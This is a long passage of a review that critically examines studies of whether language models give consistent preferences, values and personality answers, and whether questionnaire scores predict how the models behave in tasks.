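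Lopsided comparisons also make passing easy. Imagine a model that ignores the tiers but has a 90% chance at each tier of picking the ladder outcome in all 20 trials, and otherwise picks it in none. Its curve passes if all the zeros come before all the ones. The probability of that, adding up the cases with $k$ zeros, is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} 0.1^k \times 0.9^{7-k} \approx 0.54$$

So a model can score well because its choices hardly depend on the tier. Opus 4.6's average win rate was nearly flat across the tiers, which may partly explain why it has the highest score for curves that never fall and the lowest for upward trends.

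In other respects the measure is too strict. A single changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail, and many failures don't involve a cycle. For example, if the win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the model still prefers both tiers to the comparison outcome. A cycle appears only when the win rate falls from above 0.5 to below it.

At temperature zero, a model almost always gives its likelier answer, so a tiny shift around indifference can turn a win rate of 1 into 0. This makes falls in preference look bigger than they are. Ajayi and colleagues stress that the models committed firmly, with win rates mostly near 0 or 1, but a nearly indifferent model could produce the same win rates at this setting. The ten repeats in the same order also add little information, so the trend test, which treats all the trials as independent, probably finds significance too often.

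The researchers scored GLM-4.5 Base differently from the other models. They calculated its win rates from token probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip would have made a curve fail. MINT takes the model's 10.1% as strong support for the view that base models are mixtures of many personas, but the different scoring makes comparing it with the other models unreliable.

Ajayi and colleagues thought strict monotonicity might be too brittle a test, so they added more forgiving measures. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained 93% of the variation in win rates, though a curve that runs in the wrong direction can also score 100% on this measure. Across all configurations, 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend.

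They also tested whether the tiers help to predict choices that the analysis hadn't yet used. For each ladder, they fitted this formula to 80% of the pairings between a tier and a comparison outcome:

$$P(\text{picks tier } t \text{ over } c) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta(t-4) + \gamma_c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $\beta$ is the effect of moving up one tier, and $\gamma_c$ allows for some comparison outcomes being harder to beat. The researchers then checked, on the remaining pairings, how often the formula gave a higher probability to a trial in which the model picked the tier than to one in which it didn't. It did so 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the tier labels. The models' choices clearly respond to improvements in an outcome, even though many of their curves don't rise at every step.

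### Whether the ladders are at fault

One language model wrote the ladders and another approved them, so a tested model might fail only because it disagrees about which tier is better. The researchers checked this by having the tested models compare the tiers directly. The models agreed with the intended order in 97.3% of trials on average, and none that took this check scored below 90.8%.

GPT-5.4 without reasoning is the clearest case of failures that disagreement about the order can't explain. It agreed with the order in every trial for 70 of the 100 ladders, yet 58.7% of its curves failed. Even if every curve from the other 30 ladders failed, about 41% of the curves from those 70 must have failed too. Some of those failures may be tiny shifts near indifference.

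The audit gave weaker evidence that each step changed only one quality. Of the 146 ladders, nine passed that check outright, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive but remained under consideration. A cycle requires only that the model prefer A⁺ to A, whatever the reason, so this weakness matters less than it seems.

Differences between topics are much less certain. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the percentages come from only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

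### Offers with different prices

Researchers can use money to test the size of a preference as well as its direction. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a customer, such as one who mainly wants a low fare, and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. The answers are therefore estimates of the customer's preferences, not the models' own.

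They asked two kinds of question, each in a fresh conversation. One was the most that the customer would pay for an item. The other was how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the customer values item $x$ at $U(x)$ dollars and it costs $p$, the offer is worth $U(x) - p$. The price change that makes item $y$, listed at price $q$, equally attractive is then

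$$r = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p]$$

For example, suppose a model says that a customer would pay at most $400 for flight X and $520 for flight Y. X costs $300 and Y costs $450, so X leaves the customer $100 better off and Y $70. When asked what price would make Y as good a deal as X, the model should say that Y needs to be $30 cheaper. If it says instead that Y could cost $20 more, that answer implies that Y is the better deal, which contradicts the maximum prices it gave.

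Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. For each of nine combinations of product and customer, Ford and colleagues then looked for the values that best fitted the model's average answers. For five of the six models, even the best fit missed the answers by more than chance could explain in all nine combinations. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it did so in four. The typical gap between the best fit and the answers was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

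When the researchers compared the two kinds of question, the answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. The inconsistency affects estimates of how much the customer would pay more than it affects which offer is preferred. Rejection counts are a poor way to rank the models. Qwen had the fewest rejections, probably because its answers varied more, which made disagreements harder to detect, but it had the largest error on hotels.

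Breaking a change into smaller steps made the stated prices less consistent. Ford and colleagues added up the price changes for a series of small improvements and compared the total with the answer for the whole improvement. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. That test used only four series of improvements. People's stated prices are inconsistent too, and the study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that models are worse than people.

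### Whether reasoning makes choices more consistent

In five of the six models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the share of ladder curves that never fall, but it lowered the share with a significant upward trend in all six. Part of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves rather than closer attention to the tiers. In the prediction test, reasoning increased the advantage of the real tier labels over shuffled ones in four models and reduced it in GPT-5.4 Mini and Nemotron.

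The big gains in the GPT-5.4 family warrant particular caution. Those models were limited to 150 or 200 output tokens when reasoning, while the others had 3,000, and the researchers discarded replies they couldn't read. If the limit cut off longer replies, the remaining ones may have come from easier comparisons.

A preregistered experiment from May 2026, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, found that models answered more consistently at higher reasoning settings. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and separately put a price on each gamble. The choice and the prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Random answers would disagree half the time, but the models' disagreements were mostly in one direction, with the models choosing the safer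 gamble and putting a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was better outright.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that reasoning models were no less biased than matched models without reasoning on 30 questions designed to reveal cognitive biases. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asking four small models to explain themselves before choosing strengthened their position bias.

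### One ordering or several

An inconsistent respondent may be combining several consistent points of view. Suppose that a model holds three orderings of A, B and C and picks one at random each time it answers:

| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

Suppose a model answers each question using one of three orderings, chosen at random with equal probability: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These totals form a cycle, though none of the three orderings does. Political theorists have long known that majority votes can form the same kind of cycle.

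Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open models. The models compared 50 items in pairs in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should kill, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels.

The researchers first tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. Under the usual noise models, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition, called *strong stochastic transitivity*, by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one presentation order at a time.

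They then fitted up to five orderings at once. If ordering $k$ has weight $\pi_k$ and gives item $i$ the score $\theta_{ik}$, the probability that the model picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the share of answers that amount to a coin flip. The mixture predicted unseen pairs as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

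The number of orderings in the car dilemmas ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although in simulations the method became less reliable at five. Several orderings don't have to mean several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which is confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models, and that errors shared between comparisons could look like several orderings.

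This account can explain only part of what happened on the ladders. Any ordering that puts A above B must either put A⁺ above B as well or put A above A⁺. It follows that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) - P(A^+ \text{ beats } B) \le P(A \text{ beats } A^+)$$

If a model prefers A⁺, an improved version of A, to A 99% of the time, a mixture of preference orderings can lower the win rate by at most one percentage point when A⁺ replaces A. Larger falls in the underlying probabilities need another explanation. At temperature zero, however, the model always gives its most probable answer, so a fall from 50.5% to 49.5% could reverse every answer. A mixture could therefore still explain failures when the model is nearly indifferent.

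A more direct test also went against the mixture account. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and read the probabilities of the answers directly. Of 60 sets of choices, 60% were compatible with a single ranking of seven moral principles, loosely defined as one where violating the higher-ranked principle always had at least a 50% chance of being picked as worse. Only 22% were compatible with any mixture of rankings. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both descriptions, and the researchers concluded that averaging had created an order that wasn't there. That conclusion may be too strong, because each set used only one presentation order. Position bias could therefore have caused some of the sets' failures to fit, and averaging over both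 orders would have reduced that bias.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a single set of utilities per topic still correctly predicted 94.4% of unseen choices across seven models. But as with the exchange rates between countries, accuracy over a varied list of outcomes doesn't guarantee consistent choices between outcomes of similar value.

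## Value questions on which large models answered consistently

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) provides the best evidence that models can answer value questions consistently. The researchers put about 8,000 questions to GPT-4o and a range of open models. The larger models were about as consistent as people, or more so.

GPT-4 listed controversial topics, such as abortion, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving, for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. It wrote about four questions on each topic, mostly yes-or-no, and labeled which answer supports the topic. It then paraphrased and translated the questions, and the total of 8,000 includes every version. The researchers checked the English paraphrases and removed three that changed the meaning. In the other languages, annotators judged that only 69% of the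 paraphrase sets kept the same meaning, so a changed answer in those languages isn't always an error.

The study measured four kinds of consistency:

- **Paraphrase**: the same answer to different wordings of one question.
- **Topic**: the same side on different questions about one topic.
- **Use case**: the same side in a multiple-choice answer and in a written paragraph of arguments, which Llama 3 classified.
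- **Translation**: the same answer in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

For comparison, 165 American crowd workers answered the controversial US questions in English. Eighty-one saw all the paraphrases of a question, and 84 saw several questions on one topic. There are no human figures for the other two measures or for uncontroversial topics.

### The Jensen–Shannon measure

The researchers read the probability that a model gave to each option and measured how far these probabilities moved between versions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ is

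$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compare $n$ versions of a question at once, they found the centroid $C$, the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all of them, and averaged each version's distance from it. The paper gives the maximum for two options as about 0.46, which matches the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms:

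$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{D_{JS}(C,P_i)}$$

Suppose a model answers yes with certainty to one wording and no with certainty to another. The centroid is 50–50, and a 75–25 split is halfway between the centroid and either answer. The centroid's divergence from that split is 0.144 and the answer's is 0.288. Their average is 0.216, and the square root of that average is 0.46. The table gives some other cases.

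| Chance of "yes", wording 1 | Chance of "yes", wording 2 | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the third row, the model's more likely answer changes from yes to no, but this barely affects the score. That is reasonable for a model that is nearly undecided, but it puts people at a disadvantage, because an equally undecided person can only tick yes or no and scores 0.46 for switching between them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency for this reason. When they used only each model's top answer and measured the spread with entropy, the gap between models and people narrowed.

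The last row matters too. A respondent that is split 50–50 on every question gets a perfect score.

### Results for models and people

Across the controversial US topics, topic inconsistency averaged 0.29 for people, 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, and 0.12 for the base model it was built on. The chat model scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and people's scores also varied considerably by topic.

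Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as topic-consistent on uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was 17% more topic-consistent. Most models were somewhat less consistent when they wrote arguments than when they picked an option. The difference was largest for a Japanese model from Stability AI, which was 57% more topic-consistent in multiple choice. Offering the models a way to abstain did not significantly change their consistency.

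Being more consistent than people isn't always better on the topic measure. For example, one question is whether people could misuse euthanasia if it were legal, and another is whether it should be legal. Someone can sensibly answer yes to both, but the scoring counts the first yes as opposing euthanasia and the second as supporting it.

### Whether the models were just saying yes

In the English questions about the US, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial questions and 65% of the controversial ones. A respondent that always said yes would therefore look more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Each uncontroversial topic had four questions and each controversial one had five. If the questions where "yes" meant support were spread randomly across topics, this respondent would be perfectly consistent on about 78% of the uncontroversial topics and 12% of the controversial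 ones. The wording may therefore explain part of the gap between the two kinds of topic, but this is an inference from the design of the questions, and the study doesn't test it directly.

The individual topics give mixed evidence. "Yes" means support in all four questions on women's rights, while on euthanasia it means support in three questions and opposition in two. A respondent that always said yes would score 0 on women's rights and about 0.44 on euthanasia, very close to what Llama 3 scored. But on sex education, two of the four questions appear to be reversed, including one on whether abstinence-only teaching is best. Always saying yes would therefore give the maximum score of 0.46, yet sex education was one of the four topics on which models and people were most consistent.

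Moore and colleagues found a significant bias towards "yes", but overall consistency changed little when they recalculated it using only questions where "yes" means support. This is good evidence that the bias had little effect on consistency within topics, because a respondent that always said yes would have become perfectly consistent. The recalculation can't show whether the bias affected consistency across paraphrases, where such a respondent would be perfectly consistent with or without the reversed questions. But "yes" means the same thing in every paraphrase of a question, so mixing questions where it means support with questions where it means opposition can't explain why paraphrase consistency was also higher on uncontroversial topics.

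The researchers also randomised the order of the options, so a tendency to pick the first one would have made the models look less consistent.

### Why base models did best on one test and worst on another

Base models were generally more consistent than the chat models built on them, though Llama 3 was an exception on paraphrases. The base models' consistency also varied little from topic to topic. Across topics, Llama 3's base model ranged from 0.07 to 0.20, while its chat model ranged from 0 to 0.45.

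One possible reason is that the base models' answers depended little on the question. Answers that always stay near 50–50 would produce low, even scores like these, and the census study found that base models' answers were spread almost evenly once it averaged over option orders. The base models also needed an example of the answer format, and its answer was "yes", which may have pushed all their answers the same way.

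In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained to follow instructions answered more consistently than its base version. They gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO-300 and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the options. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a model answers items about the same trait, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for Google's base model PaLM 62B and averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for the version trained to follow instructions.

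The same split appeared when the researchers correlated each trait's scores on the two questionnaires:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o reached 0.90. Among instruction-tuned models of the same family, larger ones generally did better.

Both studies tested the base version of Llama 2 70B. It was more consistent than its chat version in one study but showed no correlation in the other, because the studies define consistency differently. Scores on the Jensen–Shannon measure are better when answers stay the same, whereas alpha and correlations are high only when answers vary together from one biography to the next. A model that gives nearly the same flat answer to everything therefore scores well on the Jensen–Shannon measure and poorly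 on alpha and correlations.

The high alphas are also stronger evidence of consistency here than on most questionnaires, because about half the items in the IPIP-NEO-300 are reverse-keyed. But the prompts differed mostly in the biography, so the result shows that larger instruction-tuned models can stay in character across hundreds of separate questions. It provides little evidence about the model's own traits, and it would not reveal a bias common to all 1,250 prompts. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

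### One questionnaire in 2,500 settings

*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* tested a model's default answers, without the biographies. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire in every combination of five instructions, five item wordings, ten languages, five label styles and two option orders. About 3% of the results were outliers, nearly all of them in Arabic or Chinese with numbered options that started from "strongly agree".

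Across all the settings, the standard deviation of each trait score was 0.3 or 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. The paper treats this as evidence of reliability. But the human figure describes how much people differ from one another, while the model's describes how much one model differs from itself. A fairer comparison is with how much one person's score wobbles on retesting. If people's scores have standard deviation $s$ and correlate at $r$ between two sittings, that wobble is

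$$s\sqrt{1-r}$$

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found retest correlations between 0.716 and 0.931 for people on two other personality questionnaires. With $s = 0.8$, these correlations imply that a person's score varies by about 0.2 to 0.4. The comparison is rough, but it favours GPT-3.5, whose scores varied about as much as a person's even though the wording and language kept changing.

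The researchers also repeated the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, a period in which OpenAI updated the model. The average openness score, for example, stayed between 4.01 and 4.23. The only significant deviation was one high agreeableness score.

None of the 2,500 settings reversed the meaning of an item, so a model that tended to agree, or to give the admirable answer, could have answered consistently across all of them. The paper suggests testing negated items next.

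### Value profiles with a human-like structure

In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, 19 basic values form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. For example, people who prize independence tend to like novelty and care less about conformity. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested whether models' answers follow this pattern. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, each answered a 57-item questionnaire 300 times per prompt, with all the items presented at once.

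Rozen and colleagues mapped each model's answers, placing values that rise and fall together close to each other, and compared the result with a map for people. With the plain questionnaire, the distance between the two maps ranged from 0.42 to 0.92, where 0 is a perfect match. Either the runs were nearly identical, which leaves no correlations to map, or a model gave conflicting answers to questions about the same value. They conclude that a model can't be treated as an individual with coherent priorities.

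The distance fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when a single sentence added to the prompt told the model to answer as a person who, for instance, obeys all rules and laws. The model rated that value and its neighbours on the circle highly and gave the opposite values low ratings, although the prompt mentioned neither the neighbouring nor the opposite values. Invented biographies and names helped less in most cases. Because the models could see the whole questionnaire, some of this coherence may come from matching earlier answers.

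Moore and colleagues seem to contradict this by reporting that models can't be steered by Schwartz's values. They told models to answer according to a named value, such as "self-direction", and found that unrelated values usually moved the answer more than the relevant one. But their method may hide successful steering. If a model already assigns 95% probability to the answer that a creative person is like it, adding "self-direction" can raise that by at most five percentage points, while a conflicting value could reverse the answer.

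### Models from 2026

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human respondents on eleven tests, which included repeated and paraphrased questions, and found that the models often answered more consistently than the people did. This counts as a fault in the benchmark because it tests whether models can stand in for human respondents, who do change their answers. The same consistency is useful to someone who wants to know what a model itself will say.

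In Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an 18-item questionnaire ten times each. Its items cover whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model's scores varied little between repetitions, and telling the models "You are a philosopher" or "You are an AI agent" didn't change them. The models also differed from one another less than people do, so consistent scores don't necessarily distinguish one model from another.

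Some new models answer inconsistently even when the question stays the same. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer two survey questions as particular people, ten times each at a low temperature. On an agreement index where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), where models answered European survey questions without a fixed format, the DeepSeek models, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at medium and high reasoning effort, were noticeably less consistent than Moore and colleagues' results would suggest.

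### How the favourable and critical studies fit together

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Shu and colleagues mostly tested small ones, while Moore and colleagues drew their main conclusions from models with at least 34 billion parameters.

This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 appears on both sides. It changed sides on many Political Compass propositions when Röttger and colleagues reworded the prompt, yet its personality scores held steady through 2,500 settings. Averaging can account for much of the difference. If the answer to each item varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of nine items varies by

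$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.33$$

which is about what the personality study found. GPT-3.5 could therefore have been unreliable on single questions and fairly reliable on trait scores. A researcher who wants to quote a model's view on one proposition needs the first kind of stability, and one who reports an average over many items needs only the second.

The studies also varied the questions in different ways. Meyer and colleagues used reverse-keyed items, which can expose a response bias that paraphrases, translations and new labels can't. The topic measure comes closest to a reversal test because it mixes questions keyed in both directions, and the larger models still matched people on it. But its yes-or-no questions are about public issues, on which a model can have a clear position, whereas many personality items don't apply to a model.

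## Questionnaire scores compared with what models write and do

A company that gives its chatbot a sexism questionnaire wants to know how the chatbot will treat women, so a consistent score is useful only if it predicts that treatment. Jung and colleagues tested for this link by giving 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then having them write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods and advise people on dilemmas.

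### Sexism, racism and morality in 17 models

The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their scores were moderately reliable. For some of these models, the table shows the share of answers to the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory that stayed the same after each change.

| Model | Items reworded | Options reversed | "Your answer:" changed to "Your answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
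| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Rewording changed many of the models' answers, but most models were about as consistent as people. The punctuation column is a baseline for the reversed-options column. Qwen 2.5 7B kept nearly all its answers when only the punctuation changed but just a fifth when the order of the options changed, so its answers depended mostly on the order. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% in both cases, and its changes look like ordinary variation between runs, since every model answered at its default temperature.

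Scores on the tests also correlated with one another much as they do in people, which is evidence of convergent validity. Across the models, the rank correlation was about 0.5 between sexism and racism, 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism, and about −0.3 between fairness and hostile sexism.

A tendency to agree with statements could help produce the two positive correlations, because agreeing raises the score on most items in the sexism inventory, and the morality questionnaire has no reverse-scored items. But that tendency would raise fairness and hostile sexism together, and those scores moved in opposite directions. Training is a more plausible explanation, because a model that has learned to reject prejudiced statements and endorse fair ones will show the expected pattern regardless of how it treats the people concerned. The evidence is also thin, since a rank correlation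 across 17 models has to reach about 0.49 to be statistically significant, and several of these models are closely related.

For ecological validity, Jung and colleagues paired each questionnaire with a task that people actually give to chatbots:

- **Reference letters (sexism)**: Each model wrote 48 letters for "Kelly" and "Joseph", who varied in age and occupation. The researchers counted words that studies of human letters associate with men, such as "confident" and "brilliant", and with women, such as "warm" and "diligent".
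- **Housing (racism)**: A user who described themselves as white or Black asked for five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 in a large American city. The score is how much better off the neighbourhoods suggested to white users were, on an index that adds up seven standardised measures such as income and unemployment.
- **Advice (morality)**: The models advised people on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority or purity.

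Centaur couldn't follow the instructions for these tasks, which left 16 models. For sexism and racism, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with task results, sometimes strongly, so the models that scored as least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show the most prejudice in the tasks. For the moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. In people, by contrast, higher scores on the sexism inventory go with harsher judgements of female job applicants.

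### What the tasks measured

Model size may explain much of the negative correlation for racism. Among the 14 open models, the published housing scores have a rank correlation of 0.79 with the number of parameters. Gemma 3 1B had a racial gap of 0.01, while Qwen 2.5 72B had a gap of 3.21, equivalent to nearly half a standard deviation on each of the seven measures. A model that picked neighbourhoods at random would score 0, so the smallest model's score may reflect ignorance of American cities more than fairness.

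Jung and colleagues note that larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire and higher on the housing task. If size lowers one score and raises the other, the two will correlate negatively even if nothing else connects them. The gap would harm Black users whatever caused it, but the correlation can't show that a low questionnaire score is itself a warning sign. Researchers would have to compare models of similar ability to show that.

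The letter task has a problem with grammar. For categories of words associated with men, the score is the odds ratio

$$\text{OR} = \frac{w_m/(T_m-w_m)}{w_f/(T_f-w_f)}$$

where $w_m$ and $w_f$ are the numbers of category words in the men's and women's letters, and $T_m$ and $T_f$ are the total numbers of words. For categories associated with women, the ratio is the other way up. A model's sexism score is the average over five categories, and anything above 1 counts as stereotyped. As published, the list of "communal" words for women includes "him" and "her" but not "his". English uses "her" both for "recommend her" and for "her work", so letters about women collect more of these words automatically.

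Suppose two 400-word letters are identical apart from the pronouns, and each has 15 communal words besides pronouns, 15 possessive pronouns and 5 object pronouns. Joseph's letter contains 20 communal words and Kelly's 35. The odds ratio for that category is 1.82, and the average over all five categories is 1.16, even though the writer treated both applicants alike. The 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so pronouns probably don't fully account for their scores, but they may account for some of the differences between models.

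The advice task sometimes uses the name of a moral foundation for something the questionnaire doesn't measure. The questionnaire measures care partly by agreement that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. In one dilemma, a normally gentle dog has bitten a child, and the scoring counts advice to spare the dog as evidence against care. A model that agreed with the questionnaire item and advised sparing the dog could therefore look inconsistent.

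The two kinds of prejudice were also barely correlated in the models' behaviour. The published scores for letters and housing have a rank correlation of about 0.10, compared with about 0.5 for the two questionnaires. With only 16 models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower. The questionnaires may also have agreed partly because they share a format, which the tasks don't.

### Items that reveal what they measure

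Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, suggest that a questionnaire can give coherent results that don't carry over to behaviour because its items practically name the trait they measure. One such item is "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature". A model that recognises that this is about agreeableness can answer every agreeableness item the same way, whether or not it behaves agreeably.

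The researchers gave eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families a long and a short questionnaire on Schwartz's basic values, grouped into ten, and a long and a short one on the Big Five personality traits. They averaged the answers over both directions of the scale. For comparison, they used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real messages from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how well the replies matched their own thinking and filled in the short questionnaires. The dataset's creators tagged a reply with a value or trait if the reply's ratings had a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 with people's scores on that value or trait.

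Song and colleagues didn't ask the models to rate these replies. They calculated how likely each model was to write them. Suppose that $n_c$ replies carry the tag for value or trait $c$, and that the model has probability $p_i$ of answering the original message with reply $i$. Its score is the average of the logarithms:

$$S_c = \frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_{n_c}}{n_c}$$

They then ranked each model's ten values and five traits by each method. The table gives the average rank correlations.

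| Comparison | Values | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire with reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire with reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the replies. The figures for single models mean little, especially for traits, because a ranking of five traits can easily agree or disagree with another by chance. For example, Qwen3-235B's reply probabilities correlated at 0.90 with the long personality questionnaire and 0.05 with the short one.

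The coherence of the questionnaire answers was also missing from the reply probabilities. Song and colleagues measured coherence with eta-squared ($\eta^2$), the share of the variation between items explained by the value or trait each item belongs to. It averaged 0.53 on the long values questionnaire and 0.49 on the long personality questionnaire, compared with the 0.23 and 0.09 expected from shuffled labels. For the reply probabilities, it was 0.04 and 0.02, no better than shuffled labels.

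To test whether an item's wording reveals what it measures, the researchers showed seven of the models an item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 on the four questionnaires and 0.10 on the Value Portrait replies. A simple program that compares the meanings of texts matched 77% to 81% of questionnaire items to the right definition, but only 11% of the value replies and 26% of the trait replies, where guessing would get 10% and 20%.

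This shows that models can recognise what an item measures, but not that recognition makes their answers consistent. If it did, the models that recognise the items best should usually be the most consistent, but in the published figures they aren't. GPT-OSS-120B recognised the long personality items with an F1 of 0.98, but its $\eta^2$ was only 0.15. Gemma 3 4B was the worst at recognising them and had the highest $\eta^2$, at 0.79. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between recognition and consistency is −0.75 for personality and about zero for values. Seven models are too few to settle the matter. A better experiment would reword the items to hide the trait and see whether the consistency disappears.

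### Whether the realistic replies are a fair comparison

The replies themselves could also explain the missing structure in the reply probabilities. Forty-six people rated each reply. With so few raters, two unrelated sets of scores will correlate beyond 0.3 in either direction about 4% of the time. If the 0.3 threshold were the only filter and the values were independent, testing 520 replies against ten values would therefore tag roughly 185 replies by chance. The dataset has 284 tagged replies. If many of the tags are accidental, we should not expect a model to treat replies with the same tag alike or to guess what they measure.

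The formula adds its own noise, because as written it doesn't correct for reply length. If each token has an average log-probability of −1.5, a 20-token reply scores −30 and a 40-token reply scores −60. A preference strong enough to make every token 5% more likely would raise the longer reply's score by only about 2. The formula also doesn't reverse the scores of replies with a negative correlation, so a reply that appeals to disagreeable people can count towards agreeableness.

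The models might also never write these replies themselves. To check, Song and colleagues mixed the five replies to each message with ten the model had written and ranked all 15 by probability. The most probable of the five ranked 5.7th on average. It would have ranked about 2.7th if the five had been as natural for the model as its own replies, so they are plausible but not typical things for a model to say.

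In a last experiment, the researchers told the models to answer as a persona, such as a right-wing person, and compared the shift in their values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means that the model's values moved in the same direction as the group's, and −1 means the opposite direction.

| Persona | Long values questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
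|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.69 | −0.68 |
| Male | 0.67 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University degree | 0.10 | 0.35 |

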